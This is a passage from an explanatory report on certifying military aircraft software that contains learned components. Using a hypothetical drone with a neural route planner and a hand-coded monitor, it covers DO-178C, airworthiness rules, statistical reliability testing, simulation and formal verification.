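An auditor can start anywhere in the chain and follow it in both directions. Doing so reveals required functions that were never coded, as well as code that no requirement covers.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. The developers run the tests they wrote from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code ran. Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage, in which, as the International Federation of Airworthiness describes it, every condition must independently affect the outcome of its decision. Four tests are enough for the monitor's rule:

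| Test | Near the boundary | Closing on it | Position out of date | Turn ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the jet is closing, and tests 3 and 4 only in the age of the position. Each condition therefore changes the result by itself. If the developers had derived no test like the fourth from the requirements, they would have to find out whether they had missed a test or a requirement, or had written code that should not be there.

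### Why the records give no failure rate

Two teams could meet all 71 DO-178C objectives and still leave different numbers of mistakes in their code. Their records would not show how often flight conditions triggered those mistakes. DO-178C warns against using a software level as a failure rate.

For large airliners, regulators want each catastrophic failure to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate the hardware's contribution from the failure rates of its components. They have no such rates for software, so they assign it level A and leave it out of the calculation. The level reflects a judgement about how much care is enough, so treating it as a failure rate of one in a billion would be a mistake.

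DO-178C also leaves much of its reasoning unstated. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center ran a project, Explicate '78, to write out the standard's stated or implied argument for why software that follows it should be safe enough.

Civil airliner accidents caused by code that departed from its requirements appear to be very rare, which gives that argument some support. But software can meet its requirements and still cause an accident. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function that pushed the nose down acted on readings from a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The designers had specified the use of a single sensor, so tracing the code to its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

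British regulators have therefore also wanted a safety case for the particular aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA/Def Stan 00-970 NPA/2015-002* (2015), a proposed rule change, treats DO-178C as acceptable for safety-related software when a safety case supports it.

### Where learning breaks the chain

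A programmer writes each line of the monitor's code to satisfy a low-level requirement, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine the output of the planner's neural network. The developers can trace the requirement "stay inside the boundary" to the training data and method, but not to any particular weight.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, has been writing a standard for systems that use trained models. The committee's presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies two gaps in the current approach. People cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model, and they cannot directly trace its machine-developed low-level design to the system's requirements.

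Developers can write a full mathematical description of the trained network, treat it as the design, and check that the software on the aircraft gives the same outputs. DO-178C is well suited to this step. However, passing the check shows only that the aircraft is running the network the developers trained, including any mistakes the network learned.

Structural coverage is also much less useful, because the code is much the same whatever the network has learned. Suppose the planner has two hidden layers of 256 units. Its code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. One or two test inputs would probably run every statement and take every decision both ways, which would meet the level A coverage requirement. But each of the 512 units can be on (outputting a positive number) or off (outputting zero). That gives up to 2^512 combinations, a 155-digit number,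 and the planner may respond differently in each. Many of these combinations may never occur, but the tests would have sampled almost none of those that do.

### Four sets of airworthiness rules

DO-178C covers only software, so the authorities need other rules for the whole aircraft. The US services use MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria. NATO has STANAG 4671, an airworthiness code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, which Australia adapts for its own fleet. Britain applies more scrutiny when the risk to people is higher. These rules measure different things, so their thresholds are hard to compare directly.

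| Rules | Threshold | Treatment of an aircraft the force can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Expected losses from design faults of 0.1 to 1 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours | Programmes can tailor the criteria to how expendable the aircraft is |
| NATO | In the first edition, 1 catastrophic event per 100,000 flight hours from all causes together | A controlled crash that is unlikely to kill anyone falls into a less severe category |
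| Australia | Numerical criteria agreed with the authority for each type | The ban on single-point failures covers only catastrophic outcomes |
| United Kingdom | No fixed rate in its guidance on AI; scrutiny rises with the assessed risk to life | Low cost is not a reason for less scrutiny, but a low risk to people is |

The US figure covers aircraft losses, whether or not anyone is hurt. For a hypothetical fleet of 400 jets, each flying 300 hours a year, the upper end would mean losing about one jet a year to design faults. That rate might be acceptable for "attritable" aircraft, the Pentagon's word for those cheap enough to risk, but only if they crash away from people. Under the handbook, programmes should therefore consider people and property on the ground even when there is no crew.

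Engineers select the criteria that apply to a design, with a standard and a method of compliance for each. This selection forms the certification basis, according to *AWB-100A*, the US Air Force's overview of the process. A compliance report then points to the evidence and lists the hazards and risks of any criterion the design does not meet. Reviewers can use the two documents to see where an aircraft falls short, but not to tell whether the original selection was right. For small uncrewed aircraft, the *SUAS Airworthiness Assessment Template* focuses more narrowly on what could cause a loss of control, which safeguards exist, and how reliable the aircraft has been.

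NATO's code applies to aircraft weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. Its first edition, from 2009, set the overall limit shown in the table and also limited each separate cause to one catastrophic event per million flight hours. "Catastrophic" includes uncontrolled flight outside the planned area, because it could lead to a death. If assessors counted an airspace breach by the invented jet as catastrophic, its permitted one breach per 100,000 hours would use up the entire overall limit, leaving nothing for engine failures or a broken wing. Under the Pentagon's matrix, the same breach mattered only in the 1 case in 1,000 that killed someone.

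The code might not cover the invented jet's planner, because it excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which the flight profile is not set in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. *Certified Category UAS*, the chapter on uncrewed aircraft in the Australian Defence Aviation Safety Authority's (DASA's) design manual, lists this exclusion. It also lists supersonic flight, cyber security, weapons release and avoiding other aircraft, all of which a drone wingman could easily need.

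Australia accepts the third edition of the NATO code as a starting point and adds its own requirements on each of those subjects. Aircraft in the "Certified" category will fly over populous areas and in any class of airspace they are equipped for, so DASA treats them much like crewed aircraft. It makes some exceptions, such as not requiring an emergency beacon to help rescuers find survivors. It does require a flight recorder on board, because a recorder on the ground would miss data when the link failed.

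Designers of an armed aircraft should consider how a weapon reaches a predetermined safe state when the link is lost. They also cannot rely on an onboard pilot to see or feel that a weapon has failed to separate. NATO derived its code from a civil code for small aircraft, which had no reason to address these problems.

The Australian approach is most distinctive in how it treats risk that remains after design. The Australian Department of Defence requires numerical safety criteria at the start. Later modifications must also meet them unless the authority agrees otherwise. The department objects that MIL-STD-882E lets a US programme official accept a hazard that does not meet its safety target, and says this may conflict with Australian workplace safety law. Australia can also approve a shortfall, but only if meeting the target would harm military capability unacceptably and the operational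 commander has decided that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

In Australia, the invented jet's developers would also need the authority's agreement before allowing the planner a higher failure rate on the grounds that the jet is rarely near a boundary. They might argue, for example, that the jet spends only 2 per cent of each flight there, so the planner can fail 50 times as often as it could if the jet were always there. Requiring agreement seems wise, because a change of mission could keep the jet near a boundary for hours with no change to its software.

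### Britain's notice on AI

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (MAA/RN/2025/04, October 2025) is the fullest official military guidance on learned flight software from any of these authorities. It covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, but introduces no new regulation. It builds on JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, whose five ethical principles include reliability.

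The authority requires developers to assure a system built with AI to the required level, as they would a system built any other way, but concedes that they cannot use the usual methods, particularly for low-level requirements. They should set performance targets for each AI component in its intended setting and show that it meets them, with a degree of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the component replaces a person or older software, it may be enough for it to perform as well overall. The safety case also has to include the uncertainty in any estimate of risk.

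For an aircraft going through full certification, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item. In this formal record, the applicant and the authority agree how to handle an issue that the normal rules do not settle. For the invented jet, the item might set out which parts are learned, what the planner must achieve, what evidence the developers will provide and which safeguards limit the harm if the planner is wrong. Raising it early matters because developers cannot easily add a missing data requirement after training the network.

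The authority wants applicants to explain how their hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements, learning methods and checks on the result together meet the user's intent. Suppose the hazard analysis finds that the jet could cross the boundary in a narrow corridor with a strong crosswind. The performance requirement might be no more than one crossing route per 1,000 hours in such corridors. A data requirement might then be that a tenth of the training cases have corridors under 10 kilometres wide with winds above 30 metres per second. The developers would choose a learning method that penalises crossings heavily and check the planner on corridors that were not in its training data. This chain of work partly replaces the missing link between a requirement and the code.

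The methods the notice recommends considering include AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York developed. AMLAS has six stages. Developers define the learned component's role in the system's safety, turn that role into safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the aircraft. At each stage, they produce evidence and an argument for the safety case.

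For the invented jet, developers would have to argue at the data stage that the airspace shapes are relevant, varied, accurate and balanced. The verification team would test with cases that the training team had never seen. AMLAS makes developers explain why their data are good enough, which a bare checklist might not. It does not set an acceptable error rate, and a well-organised argument can still depend on an unrealistic simulator.

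For early uses, the authority recommends methods such as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. The model should stay fixed in service and operate only within defined conditions. Designers should also make the system less dependent on the AI, for example by using conventionally developed monitors to limit the system's overall behaviour.

The authority is much warier of systems that adapt in flight. If the hypothetical jet's planner changed its weights after each manoeuvre, the jet would no longer be flying with the version that the testers had approved. The authority expects significant challenges in certifying such systems until engineers understand how to assure them. In uncrewed aircraft not subject to full certification, adaptive systems would probably leave a gap in the assurance, and filling it might require a safety net, a manual override,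 a "kill" switch or limits on where the aircraft flies.

The authority scrutinises these aircraft in proportion to the risk they pose to the forces' own people and the public, and also considers their technical characteristics and intended use. It accepts a civil method, Specific Operations Risk Assessment, for estimating that risk. Matching scrutiny to risk is a reasonable way to use limited effort, but evidence that is sufficient for flying the invented jet over an empty sea range would not justify flying it past a city.

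In the notice, the Military Aviation Authority says that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and no substitute for development assurance, but it accepts that normal development assurance does not fully work for AI. This is why it puts so much weight on architecture. It also wants operators to keep monitoring performance in service for evidence that the system is less safe than its safety case claims.

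### A joint standard still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE are developing a standard on machine learning in aviation, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. In August 2025, they hoped to publish it in June 2026, but were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. An armed force can use the draft as guidance, but it can't yet cite the published standard in a contract.

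The draft treats the learned model and the data processing around it as one "machine learning constituent", which developers assure as a unit. An ordinary safety assessment first sets the assurance level. The developers then define the constituent's operating conditions and performance targets, write data requirements, train the model, and check both the data and the model. In a second stage, they implement the trained model in software or hardware and verify it there, largely under existing standards such as DO-178C.

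This resembles a development record that includes a measurement partway through. The committee says safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so in addition to good records, someone has to choose the thresholds and show that the model meets them.

The first issue covers only supervised learning, with models that do not change in service, and only up to level C. It therefore excludes planners trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results, although this is a natural way to train a route planner. A second issue is supposed to cover more techniques, but EUROCAE does not expect even its study of the gaps for reinforcement learning until June 2027.

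Level C is also too low for a planner that could cause a catastrophe alone. The invented jet's designers might solve this problem with the monitor. Under ARP4754B, the civil guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, developers may be able to assure one function to level A and another to level C if the two are independent and both must fail to cause a catastrophe. A level A monitor could then allow a level C planner, provided that the planner learned from examples and was independent of the monitor. Sharing a satellite receiver could undermine that independence.

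In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space tried the draft process on two hypothetical military systems. In the first, a neural network finds F-15 and F-16 fighters in images from a refuelling tanker's cameras. A failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety, so the component needs level D.

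The refuelling system has to operate under clear and cloudy skies, which the engineers refine into sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons. Each of these four conditions must supply a quarter of the images in the main datasets. Thirty per cent of the images show only F-15s, 30 per cent only F-16s, 30 per cent both types, and 10 per cent no receiving aircraft. An auditor could trace any of these quotas back to a requirement, and could also see that the requirements omit night refuelling.

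The engineers did not have enough real images to cover all the conditions, so their process also uses images from a simulator. If the simulated clouds look wrong, the network could pass a test on these images but fail in flight. The example is good evidence that engineers can follow the draft process for a military system. It provides very little evidence about how safe the product would be, because it leaves the required accuracy as a placeholder and reports no results from a trained network.

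### Civil standards or military ones

European military rules on this subject are less advanced than civil ones. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military efforts lagged and proposed a NATO standard. EU aviation law excludes military aircraft, so each country regulates its own. The European Defence Agency coordinates common airworthiness requirements and a set of qualitative criteria that draws on existing civil and military standards. In 2025, a working group led by the agency published a white paper on trustworthy military AI. The paper recommends research and is meant to help prepare for standards, but it is not itself a standard.

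EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, the agency also extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

There are strong practical reasons to reuse civil standards. Many suppliers already know how to produce the records, and authorities know how to inspect them. More companies and regulators comment on civil standards than one defence ministry could assemble, and using these standards may help a military aircraft gain access to civil airspace. The Australians see another advantage in that recognised civil authorities do not let applicants simply accept the risk when a design misses its safety objectives.

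Supporters of separate military standards point out that civil rules assume operators will describe where and how an aircraft will fly. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that secrecy may prevent a customer from sharing this information, so engineers might train and test a neural network for the wrong conditions. A separate standard could require the obvious remedy, which is to involve the customer in training the network, but it could not give people without clearance access to secret data.

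Enemy deception is a better reason to add military requirements. In the paper's second example, a network on a drone looks for vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared images. The engineers put decoys in 10 per cent of the main datasets and 40 per cent of the robustness test set. They could do this within the civil process, which suggests that a military supplement to that process would be enough. The supplement's decoy quotas would need regular review, though, because an enemy can choose a decoy that is in none of the datasets.

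A more serious gap in the same example is that DO-178C sets no objectives for the target finder, although a wrong label could contribute to an attack on the wrong building. The target finder receives level E because it only gives information to an operator and its errors do not endanger the drone. The Airbus engineers recommend following the learning process anyway, to help the mission succeed. A military standard could make that work compulsory and add a separate scale for the harm that a mission error might cause.

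Updates probably require the largest change to the civil process. An enemy may change its decoys or jamming within weeks, so military networks may need new versions more often than civil ones. Each retrained planner has new weights, so the old test results no longer apply to it. A full approval might take longer than the new version stays useful. A military supplement could specify in advance which evidence developers must produce again. For the invented jet, developers who retrain the planner would have to repeat its tests, but the monitor's development records might still apply.

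## Statistical evidence from tests and simulation

Developers who retrain the invented jet's planner have to test it again, and the amount of testing depends on how rare airspace breaches must be. A few weeks of flying will expose a planner that breaches its airspace every week, but testers need far longer to show that a planner does so less than once per 100,000 flight hours.

### What a failure rate refers to

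To call the planner probabilistically predictable, testers need four things:

- An operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the jet has approval to fly. It might be winds below 40 metres per second, corridors at least 5 kilometres wide and working satellite navigation.
- A representative sample of that domain. If the jet will spend a tenth of its service life beside busy air corridors, about a tenth of the test hours should be there too.
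- A count of failures, using a definition of failure that the testers fixed in advance.
- A confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that count.

Learned components make the test domain hard to define. Lyon points out in *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance* (2022) that US military instructions assume testing within a defined domain and a qualified human who keeps the aircraft inside its limits. But a neural network has a near-infinite range of possible inputs, and there may be no human able to monitor it. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. It uses "coverage" to mean the range of input conditions in which testers understand the system, which is different from structural coverage in DO-178C.

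Failures are also hard to count. If the runtime monitor turns the jet away from the boundary, the planner may not have failed, because the jet might have turned in time anyway. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem in automated cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in simulation, so even a count from real flights can depend on a model.

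### Three hundred thousand hours without a breach

Suppose that the chance of a breach in any flight hour is *p*, and that it is the same in every hour and independent of what happened in the others. The chance of flying *n* hours with no breach is then

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The testers want a result that would be unlikely if the jet were no better than its limit. They set *p* at the limit and choose *n* so that the chance of seeing no breach is only 5 per cent:

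e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

For one breach per 100,000 hours, *n* is about 300,000 hours. Ten aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each would take 30 years.

A jet that only just meets its limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. Even a jet ten times better would have at least one breach in 300,000 hours, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing therefore need a much better planner than the limit requires.

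The same formula gives more manageable numbers for some of the requirements from the hazard analysis:

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures | Time for ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The planner orders a crossing route no more than once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 flight hours | About 4 months |
| The monitor misses no more than 5 in 1,000 crossing routes | 600 crossing routes | None, if engineers feed it bad routes on the ground |
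| Bad routes cause no more than one breach per 200,000 hours | 600,000 flight hours | 60 years |
| The jet breaches its airspace no more than once per 100,000 hours | 300,000 flight hours | 30 years |

Multiplying the limits in the first two rows gives the limit in the third, but this is valid only if the planner and the monitor fail independently. Testing the planner for four months and the monitor on the ground does not show that they do, so these tests alone cannot replace the 60 years of testing.

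### After a breach or a software update

Suppose a jet breaches its airspace in hour 299,000. The 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate is then about one per 63,000 hours. To bring it back to one per 100,000, the testers need 474,000 hours in total, or 47 years, without a second breach. A second breach would raise the total to 630,000 hours.

They also need to decide in advance whether to allow this second chance, because extending a test until the jet passes weakens the claim, even if all the data are genuine. If they stop at 300,000 hours with no breach but continue to 474,000 if there has been one, a jet exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

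Engineers will presumably want to fix whatever caused the breach. With conventional code, they can sometimes argue that a small correction leaves the rest of the program unaffected, but after retraining a planner they have to count flight hours from zero again. If the force updates the planner every month, its ten aircraft will fly about 830 hours on each version. A month without a breach would support a bound of only one breach per 280 hours.

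### Errors that recur with their conditions

The formula assumes that breaches happen at random, as when a worn pump fails on one flight but works on an identical one. But the planner might also make systematic errors. For example, it might misjudge every corridor less than 6 kilometres wide when the crosswind is above 30 metres per second, and any jet with the same software would repeat the error in those conditions.

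In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained how such errors can still have a rate (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Software is either correct or incorrect for a given input, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If the jet meets the dangerous combination once per 200,000 hours and nothing else stops a breach, it breaches at that same rate, which is within the limit. In a region where the combination is 50 times as common, the same software would breach once per 4,000 hours.

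Systematic errors also make some flight hours much weaker evidence than others. Ten jets crossing the same weather front on the same route are closer to one trial than to ten. Records of total hours therefore need a breakdown by condition. An enemy who discovers that the jets perform poorly in narrow corridors on windy days might force them into those conditions, and the historical frequency of those conditions would then no longer indicate how often the jets will meet them.

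### Butler and Finelli's limit on testing

Butler and Finelli divided failure rates into three bands. "Low reliability" means more than one failure per 1,000 hours, "moderate reliability" runs from there to one per 10 million hours, and "ultrareliability" is anything rarer. The invented jet's failure-rate limit falls in the moderate band, so showing by flight testing that the jet meets it would be slow and expensive but conceivable.

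If an ultrareliable system must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

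They then considered two ways around this problem, one of which was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement as engineers find and remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

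The other approach was redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their failure rates, which is extremely small. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so separately written versions can fail on the same inputs.

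Butler and Finelli showed how testers could miss this. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and coincident failures would occur about once per 10 billion hours if the versions were independent. If the true rate of coincident failures is once per 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will most likely contain none. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Testers could make the same mistake with the invented jet's planner and monitor.

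Butler and Finelli's argument has held up well. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical systems, but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Butler and Finelli ruled out measuring such reliability, but their argument leaves open whether other kinds of evidence could justify confidence in a very reliable system.

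### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian statistics is one way to combine test results with other evidence. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the results. Most engineers could not defend a probability for every possible rate, but they may be able to defend a single statement about the rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every prior that fits such a statement and reports the most pessimistic result.

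For the invented jet, suppose that design reviews and development records justify 90 per cent confidence that it breaches no more than once per million hours, which is ten times better than the limit. The most pessimistic prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly one breach per million hours and the other 10 per cent just above the limit. After *t* hours with no breach, confidence that the jet meets its limit is

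0.9e^(−t/1,000,000) ÷ [0.9e^(−t/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−t/100,000)]

This reaches 95 per cent after about 83,000 hours, which would take ten aircraft just over 8 years instead of 30 years. An assessor who starts with 80 per cent confidence needs 173,000 hours, and one who starts with 50 per cent needs 327,000 hours, which is longer than the test that used no prior.

The saving of more than 20 years depends entirely on the 90 per cent prior. Development records don't contain a failure rate, so an assessor has to judge what good records imply about rare breaches, perhaps from the history of similar systems. There is little such history for learned route planners. An assessor could reasonably choose 50 per cent instead, in which case the prior would save no time.

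A single breach also damages confidence more here than in the classical calculation. If one comes just after the 83,000 hours, the most pessimistic assessor suspects that the jet was never as reliable as it seemed. How far confidence falls depends on how low a failure rate the assessor thought possible. If engineers can argue that no such jet breaches less than once per 10 million hours, confidence falls from 95 to about 17 per cent, and restoring it takes a total of about 540,000 hours. Without such a floor, no amount of successful flying restores it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which an assessor who has stated too few prior beliefs has to treat any failure as very strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable.

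The type of failure also affects how much evidence is needed. Salako and Muhammad analysed a hypothetical car safety monitor that could fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who distinguished the two kinds of failure needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who ignored the distinction needed about a thousandth as many. Both used the most pessimistic prior available, but the less detailed records still gave a dangerously optimistic result. The invented jet's logs should therefore record whether its monitor turned the jet needlessly or failed to turn it when necessary.

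All of these calculations also assume that, for a given failure rate, the result of one trial does not change the probability of failure in the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when the assessor is unsure of this. As tests without failure accumulate, the cautious assessor's confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests. It then rises more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

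According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor can take successful runs as evidence that the system is "not quite good enough". A good planner with a tiny, independent chance of breaching in each hour would be expected to breach eventually, whereas a bad planner that fails only in narrow corridors could go on indefinitely without a breach if the testers never took it to one. The longer the perfect record continues, the better it fits the bad planner. The remedy is to vary the tests and find evidence that limits how strongly their results could depend on one another.

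Salako and Muhammad cite methods that use safe operation before a software update as evidence of safety afterwards, assuming that the update was an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for a correction that engineers can inspect line by line, but much weaker for a retrained network, which may perform better in crosswinds and worse in conditions nobody checked.

### Stretching the sample with simulation

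The invented planner might produce one route a minute. If a computer can test a route in a tenth of a second, it can test 18 million routes, equivalent to 300,000 hours of operation, in about three weeks. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers could measure very low failure rates for slow systems that can be tested quickly, but set such systems aside because flight controls typically process ten or more inputs a second. The Department of Defense now envisages running autonomy software through trillions of simulated scenarios, but warns that some of this software runs properly only at normal speed.

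Simulated hours support a claim about real flight only if the simulator presents each situation about as often as the jet would encounter it, and responds to the planner as the real jet and its surroundings would. Testers often simulate rare situations more frequently than they occur in flight, because most simulated hours would otherwise be uneventful.

Testers use design of experiments to choose the combinations of conditions that reveal the most from the fewest runs. With five factors at two settings each, such as wind, corridor width, traffic, position error and fuel load, testing every combination takes 32 runs. A well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and of each pair, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. The results can show, for example, that wind matters much more in narrow corridors. They don't give the breach rate for real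 flights, because strong winds appear in half the runs but not in half of real flights. The tests could also miss an error that occurs only when three conditions coincide.

Adversarial search looks for failures. An algorithm changes the wind, the traffic or the shape of the airspace, keeps the changes that bring the jet closer to the boundary, and repeats this until the jet crosses it. Related tools look for conditions where a small change greatly alters the jet's behaviour, which are good candidates for testing in real flights. Finding 40 breaches this way does not show how often they would happen in service. Finding none is encouraging, but a different algorithm might have found some.

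Testers can use rare-event sampling to estimate how often failures would occur in service. They simulate dangerous conditions far more often than the aircraft would meet them, then weight the results to correct for the difference. Suppose a jet meets narrow corridors with strong crosswinds in one of every 1,000 flight hours. If 10,000 simulated hours in these conditions produce 50 breaches, or one per 200 hours, the conditions would contribute one breach per 200,000 flight hours.

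The estimate assumes that these conditions occur in one hour per 1,000. If the true figure is one in 100, they cause a breach every 20,000 hours and the jet is well outside its limit. The testers also need evidence about other conditions. Another 10,000 simulated hours in ordinary conditions, with no breaches, would support an upper bound of only one breach per 3,300 hours in those conditions. Concentrating tests on known dangers makes the estimate for those dangers precise but provides little evidence about dangers the engineers didn't expect.

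### Whether the simulator is right

A simulator can be correct on average and still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose navigation errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 metres in flight but only 10 metres in the simulator. The simulator gets the average error right, but its simulated errors exceed 50 metres about once in 1.7 million readings, while real errors do so about once in 80. A planner that copes only with errors below 50 metres would therefore look excellent in simulation.

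The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. It also favours government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer and run the same software as the aircraft where practical. When accurate live tests disagree with large batches of simulated tests, testers should find the flaw in the model, repair it and run the simulations again. They would then be wise to check the repaired model against flights not used in the repair, since agreement with the flights used to repair it proves little.

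The differences between simulation and reality that remain after all this are called the "reality gap". They can come from uncertainty that the model leaves out, or from other aircraft that behave differently from their simulated versions. They are a particular problem for reinforcement learning, because a planner trained in the simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

Testers can't verify a simulator's predicted breach rate by counting breaches in flight tests. If the simulator predicts one breach per 100,000 hours and the jets fly 3,000 hours without one, that result fits a rate of one per 50,000 about as well. Testers learn more by comparing simulated and measured values for quantities that every flight produces, such as turning distance, position error and the delay between a command and the turn. This comparison is weaker in extreme conditions than in ordinary weather,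 because testers have the least flight data for the conditions where they most need the simulator to be accurate.

### From test results to limited approval

The Department of Defense's test guidebook of September 2025 describes a practical way to combine these methods. It is guidance for test teams, not a directive, and the department does not claim that following it guarantees success. Testers first run many cheap simulations of individual components, then use the results to choose a smaller number of expensive, realistic tests. They then add components or widen the conditions and repeat the process. The department advises against using the expensive tests for cases where the software is already known to fail or to succeed easily.

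Flying mainly borderline cases is a sensible way to find problems, but it produces a biased sample, so the proportion of failures will be a poor estimate of the failure rate in routine service. To estimate that rate, testers would need to record how they chose the cases and weight the results, or set aside some flights with realistic conditions.

The department also recommends plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time. These performance growth curves can show that a planner is improving too slowly to meet its deadline, or help estimate when it will be good enough. They are the reliability growth models that Butler and Finelli criticised, used here for a more modest purpose. A curve that falls from ten bad routes per 1,000 hours to two is useful to a programme manager, but extending it to one breach per 100,000 hours assumes that the trend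 will continue far beyond the data. The department cautions that most such models ignore changes in the environment, so a curve may improve just because flying conditions became easier.

Officials can also approve the system in stages. Under task-based certification, they approve it for particular tasks as it demonstrates them, much as a trainee pilot earns qualifications. The invented jet might first be approved to fly in a wide, empty sea range, then in narrower airspace, and finally beside an air corridor. Each stage has a smaller operating domain than full approval would, which makes a representative sample easier to collect and an unfamiliar situation less likely. Staging doesn't reduce the number of hours needed to demonstrate a given breach rate. Officials can accept a weaker bound at first only because a breach over empty sea is less likely to hurt anyone.

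The department expects testing to continue after the aircraft enters service, partly because many of the most serious failures are rare. A fleet of 400 jets, at 300 hours each per year, would fly 300,000 hours in two and a half years. If the planner only just met its limit, the force should expect about three breaches in that time.

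## Mathematical proof of software and learned controllers

Flight hours reveal rare breaches only after they happen, but engineers can use formal verification to rule out some of them in advance. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, Kathleen Fisher, a director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, contrasted formal verification with testing, which she said "can never tell you what the system will never do".

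### What a proof consists of

Suppose a hand-written rule turns the invented jet away when it is 5 kilometres from a straight boundary. To verify the rule, engineers need:

- A model of how the jet moves. It flies at 250 metres per second and begins a turn in a 60-degree bank one second after the order.
- A property, which here is that the jet never crosses the boundary.
- Assumptions about everything else. The wind stays at or below 40 metres per second and the position error at or below 50 metres.

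In the worst case from the hazard analysis, the jet needs 4.99 kilometres to turn away, so the property holds with about 10 metres to spare. If the engineers raise the wind limit to 45 metres per second, they get a counterexample, a specific case that violates the property. With that tailwind, the jet needs 5.12 kilometres and crosses the boundary by about 120 metres. Anyone can check this result by flying the case in a simulator.

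Model checking is one of several ways to search for a proof. A program explores every state of a finite model. A model of the outdated boundary from the hazard analysis could record whether the planner, the monitor and the console each hold the old or the new boundary, whether the link is up, and whether the jet is on its task or in its holding area, giving 32 states. The program follows every possible event from the starting state and soon reaches a state where the console has the new boundary but the jet is still flying its task with the old one. The sequence of events leading to that state is the counterexample.

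Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 30 of them give more than a billion. Many tools therefore turn the question into one long logical formula and pass it to a solver. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that, on the same machine, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 benchmark problems, and the best one from 2011 took 40 seconds.

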